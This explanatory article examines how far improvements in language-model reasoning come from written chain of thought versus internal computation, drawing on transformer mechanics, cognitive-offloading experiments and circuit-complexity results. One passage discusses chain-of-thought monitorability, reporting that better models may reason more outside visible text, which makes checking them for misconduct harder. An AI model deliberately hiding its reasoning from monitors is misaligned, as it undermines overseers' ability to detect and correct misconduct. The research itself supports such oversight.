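# How much of the improvement in AI reasoning comes from written text and how much from internal computation

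## Where a language model can do its reasoning

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. It can reason in the text it writes or in its internal computation, much of which never appears in the text. Since late 2024, most of the strongest models have written out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and over the same period they have become far better at mathematics, programming and science. Developers have also been improving the internal computation during this time, so a higher test score alone doesn't show which kind of reasoning got better.

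### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word; a short number such as 37 is often a single token, and a longer number may take several. To choose the next token, the network converts each token so far into a long list of numbers, called activations, and sends these lists up through a fixed stack of layers, each of which revises them. The top layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks one using these probabilities. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

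After the network produces a token, the software adds it to the text and runs the network again on the whole sequence. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 passes, each through the same number of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases its analysis on this loop.

Each pass produces a token and activations, and later passes can use both. The token enters at the bottom layer, so every layer of every later pass can use it, but it preserves very little of the computation behind it because it is a single choice from a vocabulary. The activations preserve much more. The software stores them for each token at each layer, and later passes look them up through attention, a mechanism by which a layer draws on relevant earlier tokens. However, a layer can look up only what lower layers produced. If layer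 60 computes a useful intermediate result, layer 61 can look it up in a later pass, but layer 5 can use it only if the model writes it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore claim that in the transformer, the standard design for language models, written reasoning is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

A language model can do a good deal of reasoning in its layers before it writes a word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it named the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model first activated a representation of Dallas being in Texas, then combined it with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate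 step that the model didn't write out. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such studies, describes the same process in other models, with early layers finding the linking fact and later layers using it. It also identifies the number of layers as the main limit on how many steps a model can do this way.

### 37 × 48, answered twice

Suppose a model must give the product of 37 and 48 without writing any steps. Researchers call this a no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) answer. Once the model has read both numbers, it has to compute the product within its layers, during the pass that reads the end of the question and the few passes that produce the digits.

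To multiply 37 × 48 by the school method, start with the units. 7 × 8 = 56, which gives 6 with a carry of 5. For the tens, 3 × 8 + 7 × 4 = 52, and adding the carry makes 57, which gives 7 with a carry of 5. For the hundreds, 3 × 4 = 12, and adding the carry makes 17, so the product is 1776. In general, counting positions from zero at the units, digit *k* of a product is (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10, where *s*ₖ is the sum of the products of all digit pairs whose positions add up to *k*, and *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous digit. The carries make this awkward for a language model because they come from the right, while the model writes 1776 from the left. It therefore has to compute them internally before it writes the hundreds digit.

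Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, analysed a very small, two-layer network that does this kind of sum without written steps. It multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, though it wrote the units first, which is easier. The first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products in the activations of earlier tokens. The second layer then retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. For 37 × 48, this would mean storing 24 (3 × 8) and 28 (7 × 4) at two earlier tokens and retrieving both to work out the tens digit. The researchers had trained the network on written steps, which they removed a few at a time. A network of the same design trained only on questions and answers scored below 1%.

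Large models may well do arithmetic differently. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, which is a reason for some caution about any model's account of its internal arithmetic.

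Now let the model write. One possible text has three lines:

| What the model writes | What the network must work out for that line |
|---|---|
| 37 × 40 = 1480 | that 48 splits usefully into 40 and 8; one product |
| 37 × 8 = 296 | one product |
| 1480 + 296 = 1776 | the sum of two numbers already on the page |

The network still has to compute every line, including the product of 37 and 8. Writing the steps down reduces how much any one pass has to hold. Once 1480 and 296 are written, the final passes only have to add them, however the model arrived at them. Both numbers also re-enter the network at the bottom layer, so every layer can work on them.

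Writing out intermediate steps helps only if each step is small enough for the network to manage. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), six-layer models with about 10.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) learned to break a multiplication into partial products. They got the single-digit facts and the zeros right, but the format then required them to add as many as nine terms in one step. Although they could add two numbers almost perfectly, they could not do this, and they scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, for example, the output was 43992 instead of 42269. Writing a running total after each term would have split the sum into additions of a size the network could already do.

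A model can also write a step without using it to reach its answer. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models two-digit multiplication problems in much the same layout as above. They changed one of the written partial products by between 1 and 9 and checked whether the model's sum changed accordingly. They used the results to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish adding the partial products from recalling the answer. According to the probe, Qwen3-8B wrote partial products that added up correctly but took the final answer from memory in about 24% of its responses.

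Multiplying 37 × 48 is too easy to test the best current models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 96% of four-digit products right with no written steps. The example is still useful because a reader can check it by hand, and the same division of work between written text and internal computation applies to a proof or a program that takes thousands of steps.

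### Chain of thought, from prompt to training

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. The term originally referred to a prompting method. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples before the question and included the intermediate steps, where earlier prompts would have given only the problem and the answer. The best-known example, reproduced in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), is about a man named Roger who has five tennis balls and buys two more cans. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Other researchers had already used "scratchpads" for intermediate results, mostly in work on computer programs. A few months after the Google paper, researchers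 introduced an even simpler version, in which they asked the model to think step by step.

Prompting doesn't change the network, so PaLM's gains came from the additional text, either because of what the text contained or because more tokens meant more passes through the network. This made the early results fairly easy to interpret, but the next development made interpretation much harder.

Developers began to use reinforcement learning to train models to write good chains of thought. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of writing that ended in correct answers more probable. Andrea Gregor de Varda, a researcher at MIT, says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that the models "explore the problem space themselves." In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results to the middle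 of 2023. OpenAI released o1 to the public in September 2024, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes it as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the model learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think before answering.

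We cannot tell from this comparison how much of those 62 points comes from the text. GPT-4o could write out steps too, and reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters that do the computing inside each pass. After reasoning training, a model writes longer chains of thought, but it may also have become better at producing 296 from 37 × 8, or at recognizing that 48 is nearly 50, within a single pass.

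Counting tokens does not separate the contribution of written text from that of internal computation either, although the count is a reasonable measure of effort. De Varda gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem and found that the types that took people longest also took the models the most tokens. Arithmetic used the fewest tokens, and puzzles with coloured grids used the most. The token count shows how many passes a model made, but not how much each pass accomplished.

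### Thinking mode

Users can switch long reasoning on or off in many current models. In thinking mode, the model writes a marked block of reasoning and then its reply. The user may not see the whole block. With o1, OpenAI showed only a summary, partly to keep the option of monitoring the raw text.

Switching this mode off removes the block, but the model can still reason in the reply itself, so the result doesn't measure what the model can do without written reasoning. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) shows how readily this happens in diffusion language models, which are not quite typical because they need not produce their tokens from left to right. On 250 questions from GSM8K, when the instruction specified only the wording of the final line, 96.4% of replies still contained written reasoning, and the median length was 277 tokens. When the instruction was to give only the answer, the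 median length fell to 4 tokens and the written reasoning disappeared.

With ordinary models, Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off in the settings and also began the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the answer would naturally come next. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not let outsiders start the reply this way, and the team warns that the results for these three may be skewed. Simply comparing results with thinking mode on and off will probably underestimate the value of writing, because a model can still write out its reasoning in the reply when thinking mode is off.

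### More text, better text, or more computing per token

Suppose a new model correctly answers 37 × 48, which its predecessor got wrong. The new model may have written more, for example by checking its answer of 1776 with a second calculation, 37 × 50 − 37 × 2. It may have written better steps, going straight to 1850 − 74 in no more tokens than the old model used for a clumsier method. Or it may have done more computation per token and produced 1776 without writing out any steps. These changes can also occur together, and they interact. A model that does more in each forward pass can skip some written steps, so its text may get shorter while its results improve.

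A model can compute more per token without having many more layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a chain of dependent computing steps a model can run between one readable token and the next. Across models whose parameters anyone can download, this length closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown only slowly in recent years. If these models now get much more done in each forward pass, most of the improvement probably comes from how they use their layers. Psychologists face a similar question when they study cognitive offloading, such as doing sums on paper. Their basic method is to take the paper away and see what the person can still do.

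Where a model reasons matters to people who check its reasoning for signs of misconduct, because they can read only what it writes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps if they are better at predicting text or have certain architectural changes. They expect checking models' reasoning for misconduct to become harder as models improve. Two months earlier, safety researchers had said that OpenAI's new model Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

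## How offloading studies separate the two gains

A student who gets better at long multiplication on paper may have learned a neater layout or become better at mental arithmetic. Testing the student with and without paper, both before and after the improvement, helps show which. Psychologists use this approach to study cognitive offloading, which *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines as using physical action to change the processing a task requires, so that it takes less mental effort. Its examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. The review covers what makes people offload and how offloading affects their thinking.

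*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that in some experiments, people make fewer memory errors by a factor of ten or more when they can set reminders. To measure what such an aid contributes, researchers can test people with it, without it, and after they have practised with it and then lost it. The third condition matters because people who are used to an aid may perform differently without it than people who never had it.

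Asking people how well they would do alone is not a good substitute for testing them without help. *Cognitive Offloading*, the University of Cambridge's summary of the review, describes evidence that looking up facts online can make people overestimate how well they will do in later unaided tests. In another study, people with internet access became less confident.

### Taking the pen away

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. Students could not see the original and their copy at the same time, so they had to choose between memorising several pictures at once and looking back more often. Half could look back immediately, and the other half had to wait two seconds each time.

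Students who didn't have to wait looked at the original 3.6 times per arrangement on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They also finished faster, in 49 seconds instead of 55, not counting the enforced waits. But in a surprise memory test at the end, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait. Almost everyone had copied the pictures correctly, so the accuracy of the copies would not have shown these differences.

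Offloading hurt memory less when students knew a memory test was coming. In a later experiment, the researchers made some students copy one picture per look, the most offloading the task allows. Those who didn't expect the test placed 1.8 pictures correctly, while those who knew about it placed 4.2. Students who could choose how often to look scored 4.7 without a warning and 5.2 with one, and the differences between these scores and 4.2 were small enough to be chance.

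Remembering the material is different from being able to do the task unaided. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided performance directly. In the study, 137 students had to plan the shortest route through eight places on a map while following two rules about the order of visits. Some practised with a pen, which they used to mark places and keep track of the route, and others practised without one. Everyone then did one set of maps with a pen and another without.

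Students took about 75 seconds longer per map when they lost the pen, but were only about 30 seconds faster when they gained it, so the pen's value depended on what they had practised. The researchers think the pen turns route planning into a largely visual task of connecting marked points, while people without it have to plan section by section and remember the places. They think switching to this second method is harder than switching away from it. Students with high spatial working memory, the ability to keep locations in mind while using them, did not show the asymmetry.

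A second experiment, conducted online, used highlighted maps instead of a pen and included a control group that never had the highlighting. In the final test, the control group took 218 seconds per map, while the two groups that had just lost their aids took 267 and 253 seconds. Some of the slowdown seems to have come from having relied on the aids, since all three groups should have been about equally slow if the only problem were not having one.

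*Let it go*, a study of reminders, similarly warns that a drop in performance after an aid is removed doesn't by itself show how much the aid contributed. People who do worse after losing a reliable reminder may have stored less in memory, but they may also have been using a way of remembering that depended on the reminder, or been unsettled by its absence.

### A model does not learn while it writes

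People learn while they copy pictures or plan routes, but a language model's weights, or parameters, stay fixed while it writes. Choi (2026) makes a similar distinction in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counting a model's weights as part of the system's description but not the working memory it uses as it runs. If someone deletes a chain of thought from the text the model is reading, the model retains nothing from it. A surprise memory test like Grinschgl and colleagues' therefore has no equivalent within a single problem.

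Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a model's first attempt at a problem cannot affect its second. Researchers can therefore give the same network the same problem with and without written steps, in either order. Florean and colleagues had to vary the order of their test maps because people get tired and improve with practice.

Reasoning training does change the weights, however, and the model writes long solutions throughout that training. If a trained model has to answer immediately, it may do worse than its internal computation would allow, because it has learned to rely on writing. Comparing a base model with its reasoning-trained version therefore lacks the proper control, which would be a copy of the base model trained for just as long without writing any steps.

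Training a network with written steps can also improve how well it performs without them. This happened with a small network that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply, first with written steps and then without them.

Researchers also disagree about which part of a language model corresponds to the paper a person writes on. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) treats all the text a model is currently reading as its working memory. In its method, the model saves summaries of its progress to an external store and deletes the text they cover. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reserves the term working memory for the chain of thought and its stored activations, and classes the prompt as explicit memory and the weights as implicit memory. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a chain of thought as moving hidden computation into public text, which later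 passes can use or ignore. To measure how much of the reasoning a person could read, it makes sense to separate what the model writes from what it computes between one token and the next.

### The two-by-two table

For language models, the basic design needs four scores on the same problems: the base model's and the trained model's, each with and without written steps. The scores in this example are invented.

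| | No-CoT answer | With written steps | Added by writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| After reasoning training | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Added by training | 10 points | 35 points | |

From the lowest score to the highest, the gain is 60 points. Training alone adds 10 (from 20% to 30%), and writing alone adds 25 (from 20% to 45%). If the two effects simply added up, the trained model would score 55% with written steps. It scores 80%, and the extra 25 points are the interaction between training and writing:

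80 − 20 = (30 − 20) + (45 − 20) + (80 − 30 − 45 + 20) = 10 + 25 + 25

The interaction needs both training and writing, so it doesn't belong to either one. Text accounts for 25 of the 60 points (42%) without the interaction and 50 points (83%) with it. Splitting the interaction equally would give text 62.5%, but an equal split is only a convention, and no further testing of these two models under these two conditions could show that it was right.

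The text gain is the part of an improvement that disappears when the model isn't allowed to write out its steps, and the internal gain is the part that remains. Of the full 60 points, the text gain is therefore 50, or 83%, and the internal gain is 10. But people rarely care about this comparison, because it starts from a base model that was not allowed to write. If both models can write, the score rises from 45% to 80%, or 35 points. Of these, 10 remain in no-CoT answers and 25 disappear, so text's share is 71%. The same four scores have now given 42%, 71% and 83%, so a published split for a real model is hard to interpret unless we know which improvement it divides.

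### When better text comes from better weights

A text gain can depend on improvements inside the network. Suppose reasoning training teaches a model to work out 37 × 48 by calculating 37 × 50 and subtracting 37 × 2. The gain disappears if the model can't write out its steps, so it counts as a text gain. But the model uses this better method because training changed its weights. The gain therefore comes from both sources, with better internal computation producing better text.

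Small internal improvements can also have large effects when a model writes out its steps. Suppose a problem takes ten written steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the problem 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 97%, it solves the problem 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the time, even though it writes no more than before and follows the same plan. Without written steps, it might fail nearly every time before and after training, and the whole improvement would then appear in the table as a text gain.

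Written text also affects the network's internal computation. Pan and colleagues describe evidence that chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to retrieve and update information step by step, although it often follows several paths in parallel. When researchers stop a model from writing, they may therefore change how it computes as well as remove its written steps.

Researchers can separate better steps from better use of them by giving one model's steps to the other. Suppose training raises a model's score from 45% to 80%, and the base model scores 70% when it continues from the trained model's steps, cut off before the answer. We could then credit 25 of the 35 points gained to better steps, and the remaining 10 to what the trained model does with them. This only works if the steps don't nearly reveal the answer, as they would if a solution to 37 × 48 stopped after "1480 + 296" and left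 only the addition.

### What can distort the four scores

The most common problem is that a model still writes its steps in the visible answer when it is supposed to answer without CoT. If the trained model in the example did this and scored 55% instead of 30%, its internal gain would appear to be 35 points instead of 10. If the trained model had learned to rely on writing, it would do unusually badly when it had to answer at once, which would lower the estimate of its internal gain.

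If a model saw the test problems during training, it may recall the answers, which raises its no-CoT score without any improvement in reasoning. Recall can also affect the scores with written steps, because a model doesn't always use the steps it writes. New problems reduce this risk, but the model may still have memorised common parts of them, such as the product of two small numbers.

Scores close to 100% hide differences, as the accuracy of the students' copies did. Gemini 3 Flash already gets nearly all four-digit products right without written steps, so writing can add very little on that test. A ceiling can also reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose that on an easier test the base model scores 70% without text and 95% with it, while the trained model scores 85% and 99%. Writing adds 25 points before training and 14 afterwards, for an interaction of −11. The trained model had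 only 15 points left to gain, so the interaction would be negative even if training had not made writing less useful. On very hard tests, both no-CoT scores may be near zero even if the network has improved.

Which gain looks larger can also depend on the unit of measurement. Florean and colleagues found that both groups that had practised without a pen became faster when they got one, but only one group's routes became significantly shorter. For models, the main alternative to percentage points is equivalent compute, which is how much more computing power developers would have to use in training to get the same improvement. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 5 points to no-CoT scores and 20 points to scores with written steps. The 10-point rise in no-CoT scores would then correspond to a 100-fold increase in compute, and the 35-point rise with written steps to only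 about a 56-fold increase. The no-CoT gain would be less than a third of the other in points, but larger in equivalent compute.

The table also can't separate the effect of the written steps' content from the effect of the extra passes through the model that come with writing them. To separate the two, researchers use filler tokens, which are meaningless text placed before the answer.

### Automatic notes and supplied solutions

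*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave ten models tests that psychologists normally use on people. In the spatial working memory test, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to work out a hidden card-matching rule that changes without warning. A model retains nothing between turns on its own, so the researchers included the full history of moves in every prompt. They then added automatic notes at each turn that restated the current situation and earlier actions.

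The notes had no significant effect on the box test. They helped more consistently with card sorting, and on the hard version with images the improvement just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The researchers' explanation is that the history already contained everything the model needed to know about the boxes, but it didn't include the model's current guess about the card-sorting rule, which the notes recorded.

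In the same study, 11 people scored 0.90 out of 1 on the box test from memory and 0.98 when they could see their past moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. Some models did very badly on the image versions even with the full history. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the image, although it added no new information about the state of the game. Notes that help a person remember may therefore do little for a model unless they also present the information in a form it can use more easily.

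This is only a partial test of offloading, because the researchers supplied the notes and the models could still reason in text. When the team turned reasoning off in a different test, which used symbol patterns, four models did significantly better on the multiple-choice version, a negative effect of writing in the table's terms. The researchers think long reasoning made the wrong options more distracting. Some models had also used up their output limits while reasoning about these puzzles, which may have contributed.

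Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, looked for offloading inside the network. They measured how much the activations at each layer change from one token to the next. Their score for a response of *T* tokens is

StALT = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σₜ Σₗ *W*[*t*, *l*] × ‖*h*[*t*, *l*] − *h*[*t* − 1, *l*]‖

where *h*[*t*, *l*] is the list of activations at token *t* and layer *l*, and the double bars give the size of the change. The weights *W* add up to 1 at each token and are largest for the layers that transform the activations most. Reasoning models generally had higher scores when they got a problem right than when they got it wrong, particularly in mathematics.

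The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, math problems with none, half or all of a solution written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. In a fourth condition, they also included the final answer. As they supplied more, Qwen3-4B got more problems right and wrote much less. Its internal activity fell among both correct and incorrect responses. But its average across all responses fell with half a solution and then returned almost to its starting level with the full one.

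Average activity can stay about the same while activity falls in both correct and incorrect responses, because correct responses have more activity and become more common. As an invented example, suppose activity is 10 for correct responses and 6 for incorrect ones, and the model gets half the problems right. The average is 8. With a full solution, activity falls to 8.5 and 5, but the model now gets 85% right, so the average is still about 8.

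Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the supplied steps replaced internal computation. That is plausible, but the change in accuracy moved some problems that the model used to get wrong into the correct group, so the comparison within each group no longer covered the same problems. Activity might also have fallen because the model was repeating text from the prompt, which may be easier to predict than its own solution. Comparing activity on the same problems, with some control for copying, would be more convincing.

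The researchers also trained the model on written solutions to a set of problems, then tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while internal activity fell steadily. They interpret this as the model relying more on memorised patterns. If they are right, the higher accuracy does not reflect better reasoning.

Their comparison of Qwen3-4B before and after reasoning training comes closer to the two-by-two design. With thinking mode off, the trained model was clearly more accurate than the base model and had more internal activity, although its responses were only modestly longer. Turning thinking mode on further increased accuracy, internal activity and response length. This suggests that training did more than lengthen the text. The comparison doesn't isolate the internal gain, because the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning even with thinking mode off.

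## Why written steps add computing power

A language model that has to answer immediately can complete only a limited number of dependent steps, however wide its layers are. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but a step that needs another step's result must happen in a later layer. When the model writes that result down, the next pass can use every layer to build on it.

Researchers have seen signs of this limit in real models. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models with too few layers failed questions that link several facts. They also cite Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that models often got two-step questions wrong because they completed the first step too late in the stack of layers. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the rest of the pass corrected some of these errors, and writing the result down has a similar effect.

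### Shuffling five cards

Some problems need more sequential steps as they get longer. For example, if five cards start in the order 1 2 3 4 5, swapping the first two gives 2 1 3 4 5, and then moving the first card to the end gives 1 3 4 5 2. Making the same two moves in the opposite order gives 3 2 4 5 1. A model that reads a long list of such moves and has to give the final row can't just count how often each move occurs, because the order matters. Counting would be enough to add up a list of numbers, and attention can count across a whole list at once.

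The network can work faster by combining neighbouring moves into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, instead of making the moves one at a time. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 moves and 20 rounds for about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is its longest chain of gates from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits are a good match because a transformer also does its work in a fixed number of parallel stages. Two classes of problem matter most here:

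- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. The circuits may use gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve when the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing shortcut.

Barrington proved in 1986 that composing shuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If fixed-depth circuits could solve it for lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Theorists conjecture that they can't, and most of the results below depend on this or a similar conjecture.

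Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. When the networks wrote out the running result after each move, they did the task well.

The benefit of written steps seems to come from feeding the intermediate results back into the networks, not just from giving them more to learn from. To test this, the researchers also trained networks to predict the running result at each position in the list, without feeding those predictions back in as input. These networks had the same intermediate results to learn from but still couldn't do the task well.

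The team also tried repeated squaring, in which each result is squared and replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number. If the starting number is 5 and the divisor is 23, the first four results are 2, 4, 16 and 3. Under standard conjectures, some versions of this problem have no shortcut like pairing, although the prime divisors in the experiment did not fully meet the conditions for those versions. The problem was hard for networks to learn without written steps, but with them a single layer was enough.

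### What the theorems prove

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computing power depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. Here, *n* is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the card shuffles |
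| About *n*² | Also whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For the cards, the states are the 120 possible orders. To imitate the machine, the transformer writes the new state as a token after each move. In the next pass, it uses attention to look up the next move and combines that move with the state it has just written.

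The same idea works for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which can also store symbols on a tape. Here each token records a change: the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moves. When the transformer needs to know what is at some position on the tape, it looks for the most recent change there. One written token is enough for each step of the machine, so

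TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

A transformer that writes *t* tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in *t* steps, but nothing that needs much more than *t* cells of memory.

These proofs assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text length. The constructions also need an idealised form of attention, which averages equally over the tokens it selects, and a slightly more general version of the usual normalisation step. The limits on what a transformer can compute hold without these last two assumptions.

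Li and colleagues use fixed-precision numbers, which are closer to real hardware, and round after every operation. Under these conditions, a single pass is even weaker and can't determine whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. But with *T* written tokens, a transformer can reproduce any circuit with *T* gates by writing the value of one gate at a time. Their theorem allows a different network for each input length, which is a weaker requirement than having one network work for all lengths.

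In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken as remainders after division by a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth can answer these problems directly only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it writes out the working, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, and the network's width can stay the same for problems of any length. The researchers also trained networks on these two tasks and on two standard programming problems. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly below 60%. Networks that learned to write out solutions succeeded consistently and could also solve somewhat longer problems.

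The extra computing power comes from returning intermediate results to the start of the network, and those results don't have to be in words. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), transformers that loop their hidden activations can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations.

### What is possible and what training finds

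The theorems show that some weights can solve a problem with written steps, but training may not find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limits on a single pass are firmer, because if no weights can solve a problem in one pass, no amount of training will help.

Multiplication shows how large this gap can be. Li and colleagues note that multiplying binary numbers of any length is in TC⁰, so a wide enough transformer of fixed depth could work out any digit of a product in one pass. The theorems don't imply that 37 × 48, or even a much longer multiplication, needs written steps. Yet Bai and colleagues' small network had to train with written steps before it learned to multiply without them, so the difficulty with multiplication seems to be finding the method.

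The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't predict where a particular model will fail. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 20 layers would be enough for a million card moves. The small networks in the experiments failed on far shorter lists, though a large model might do better.

Written steps can also help when a single pass would be deep enough. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing one of *N* possible answers. They argue that, for a given amount of training data, the error grows in proportion to *N*^(2/*d*), where *d* is roughly the number of independent dimensions the model uses to represent the text. If the model instead makes several smaller choices, with *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on options, the errors add up to at most

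*m*₁^(2/*d*) + *m*₂^(2/*d*) + …

For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible answers and *d* is 4. A direct choice has a relative error of √10,000 = 100. Four choices among ten options each reduce it to 4 × √10 ≈ 12.6. But splitting the task further, into about 13 two-way choices, raises the error to around 19, so smaller steps are not always better. The best number of options per step is *e*^(*d*/2), or about 7 in this example.

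As evidence, the team reports that Qwen3-32B's predictions were much less uncertain for the next token in written solutions to GSM8K problems than for an answer given immediately. This fits the theory, though much of a written solution is also easy to predict because it repeats numbers and phrases from the problem. The theory assumes the same amount of training data for every step, which is unlikely for unusual problems.

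### More steps in a row or more work at once

A chain of thought gives a model more parallel width, which lets it do more steps at the same time, and more serial depth, which lets it do more steps one after another. Each token adds width because it is another position at which the network computes, and depth because it carries a result back to the bottom layer.

Filler tokens provide almost only width. A thousand dots before the answer give the network a thousand more positions to work with at every layer. This could help with checking whether any two numbers in a long list add up to 100, since different positions could check different pairs. But the dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. A long list of card moves would still need just as many rounds, all within the same stack of layers. Li and colleagues use this limit to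 explain why a model in Wei and colleagues' experiments did no better when it wrote only dots than when it answered directly.

Width can replace depth, but the width required soon becomes impossibly large. A network could in principle store the answer to every possible list of card moves. With two kinds of move, there are about a million lists of 20 moves and about 10³⁰ lists of 100. The theorems rule out storing every answer by limiting how fast the network can grow as the lists get longer.

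The same trade-off explains why a very short chain of thought adds so little in theory. Ten tokens with two possible values each allow only 1,024 different texts. A wide circuit could check all of them in parallel and select the one the model would have written, without writing any tokens.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computing steps that does not pass through anything a person can read. They treat a model's whole response as one large circuit, with each pass feeding into the next, and take the longest path between readable points. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens.

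Each gate in their circuits handles at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two levels, and adding 1,024 takes ten. The researchers prefer this to counting layers because it's often unclear what should count as a layer. Since different circuits can compute the same function *f*, they use the shallowest one of reasonable size:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

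"Reasonable" here means that the number of gates is at most polynomial in the number of network parameters, which rules out giant lookup tables. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, so in practice the researchers calculate an upper bound from the network's actual design.

A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a total depth of 9 steps. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two levels, and applies the function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes 3.

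For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the same method gives

4370 + 8 × log₂ *T*

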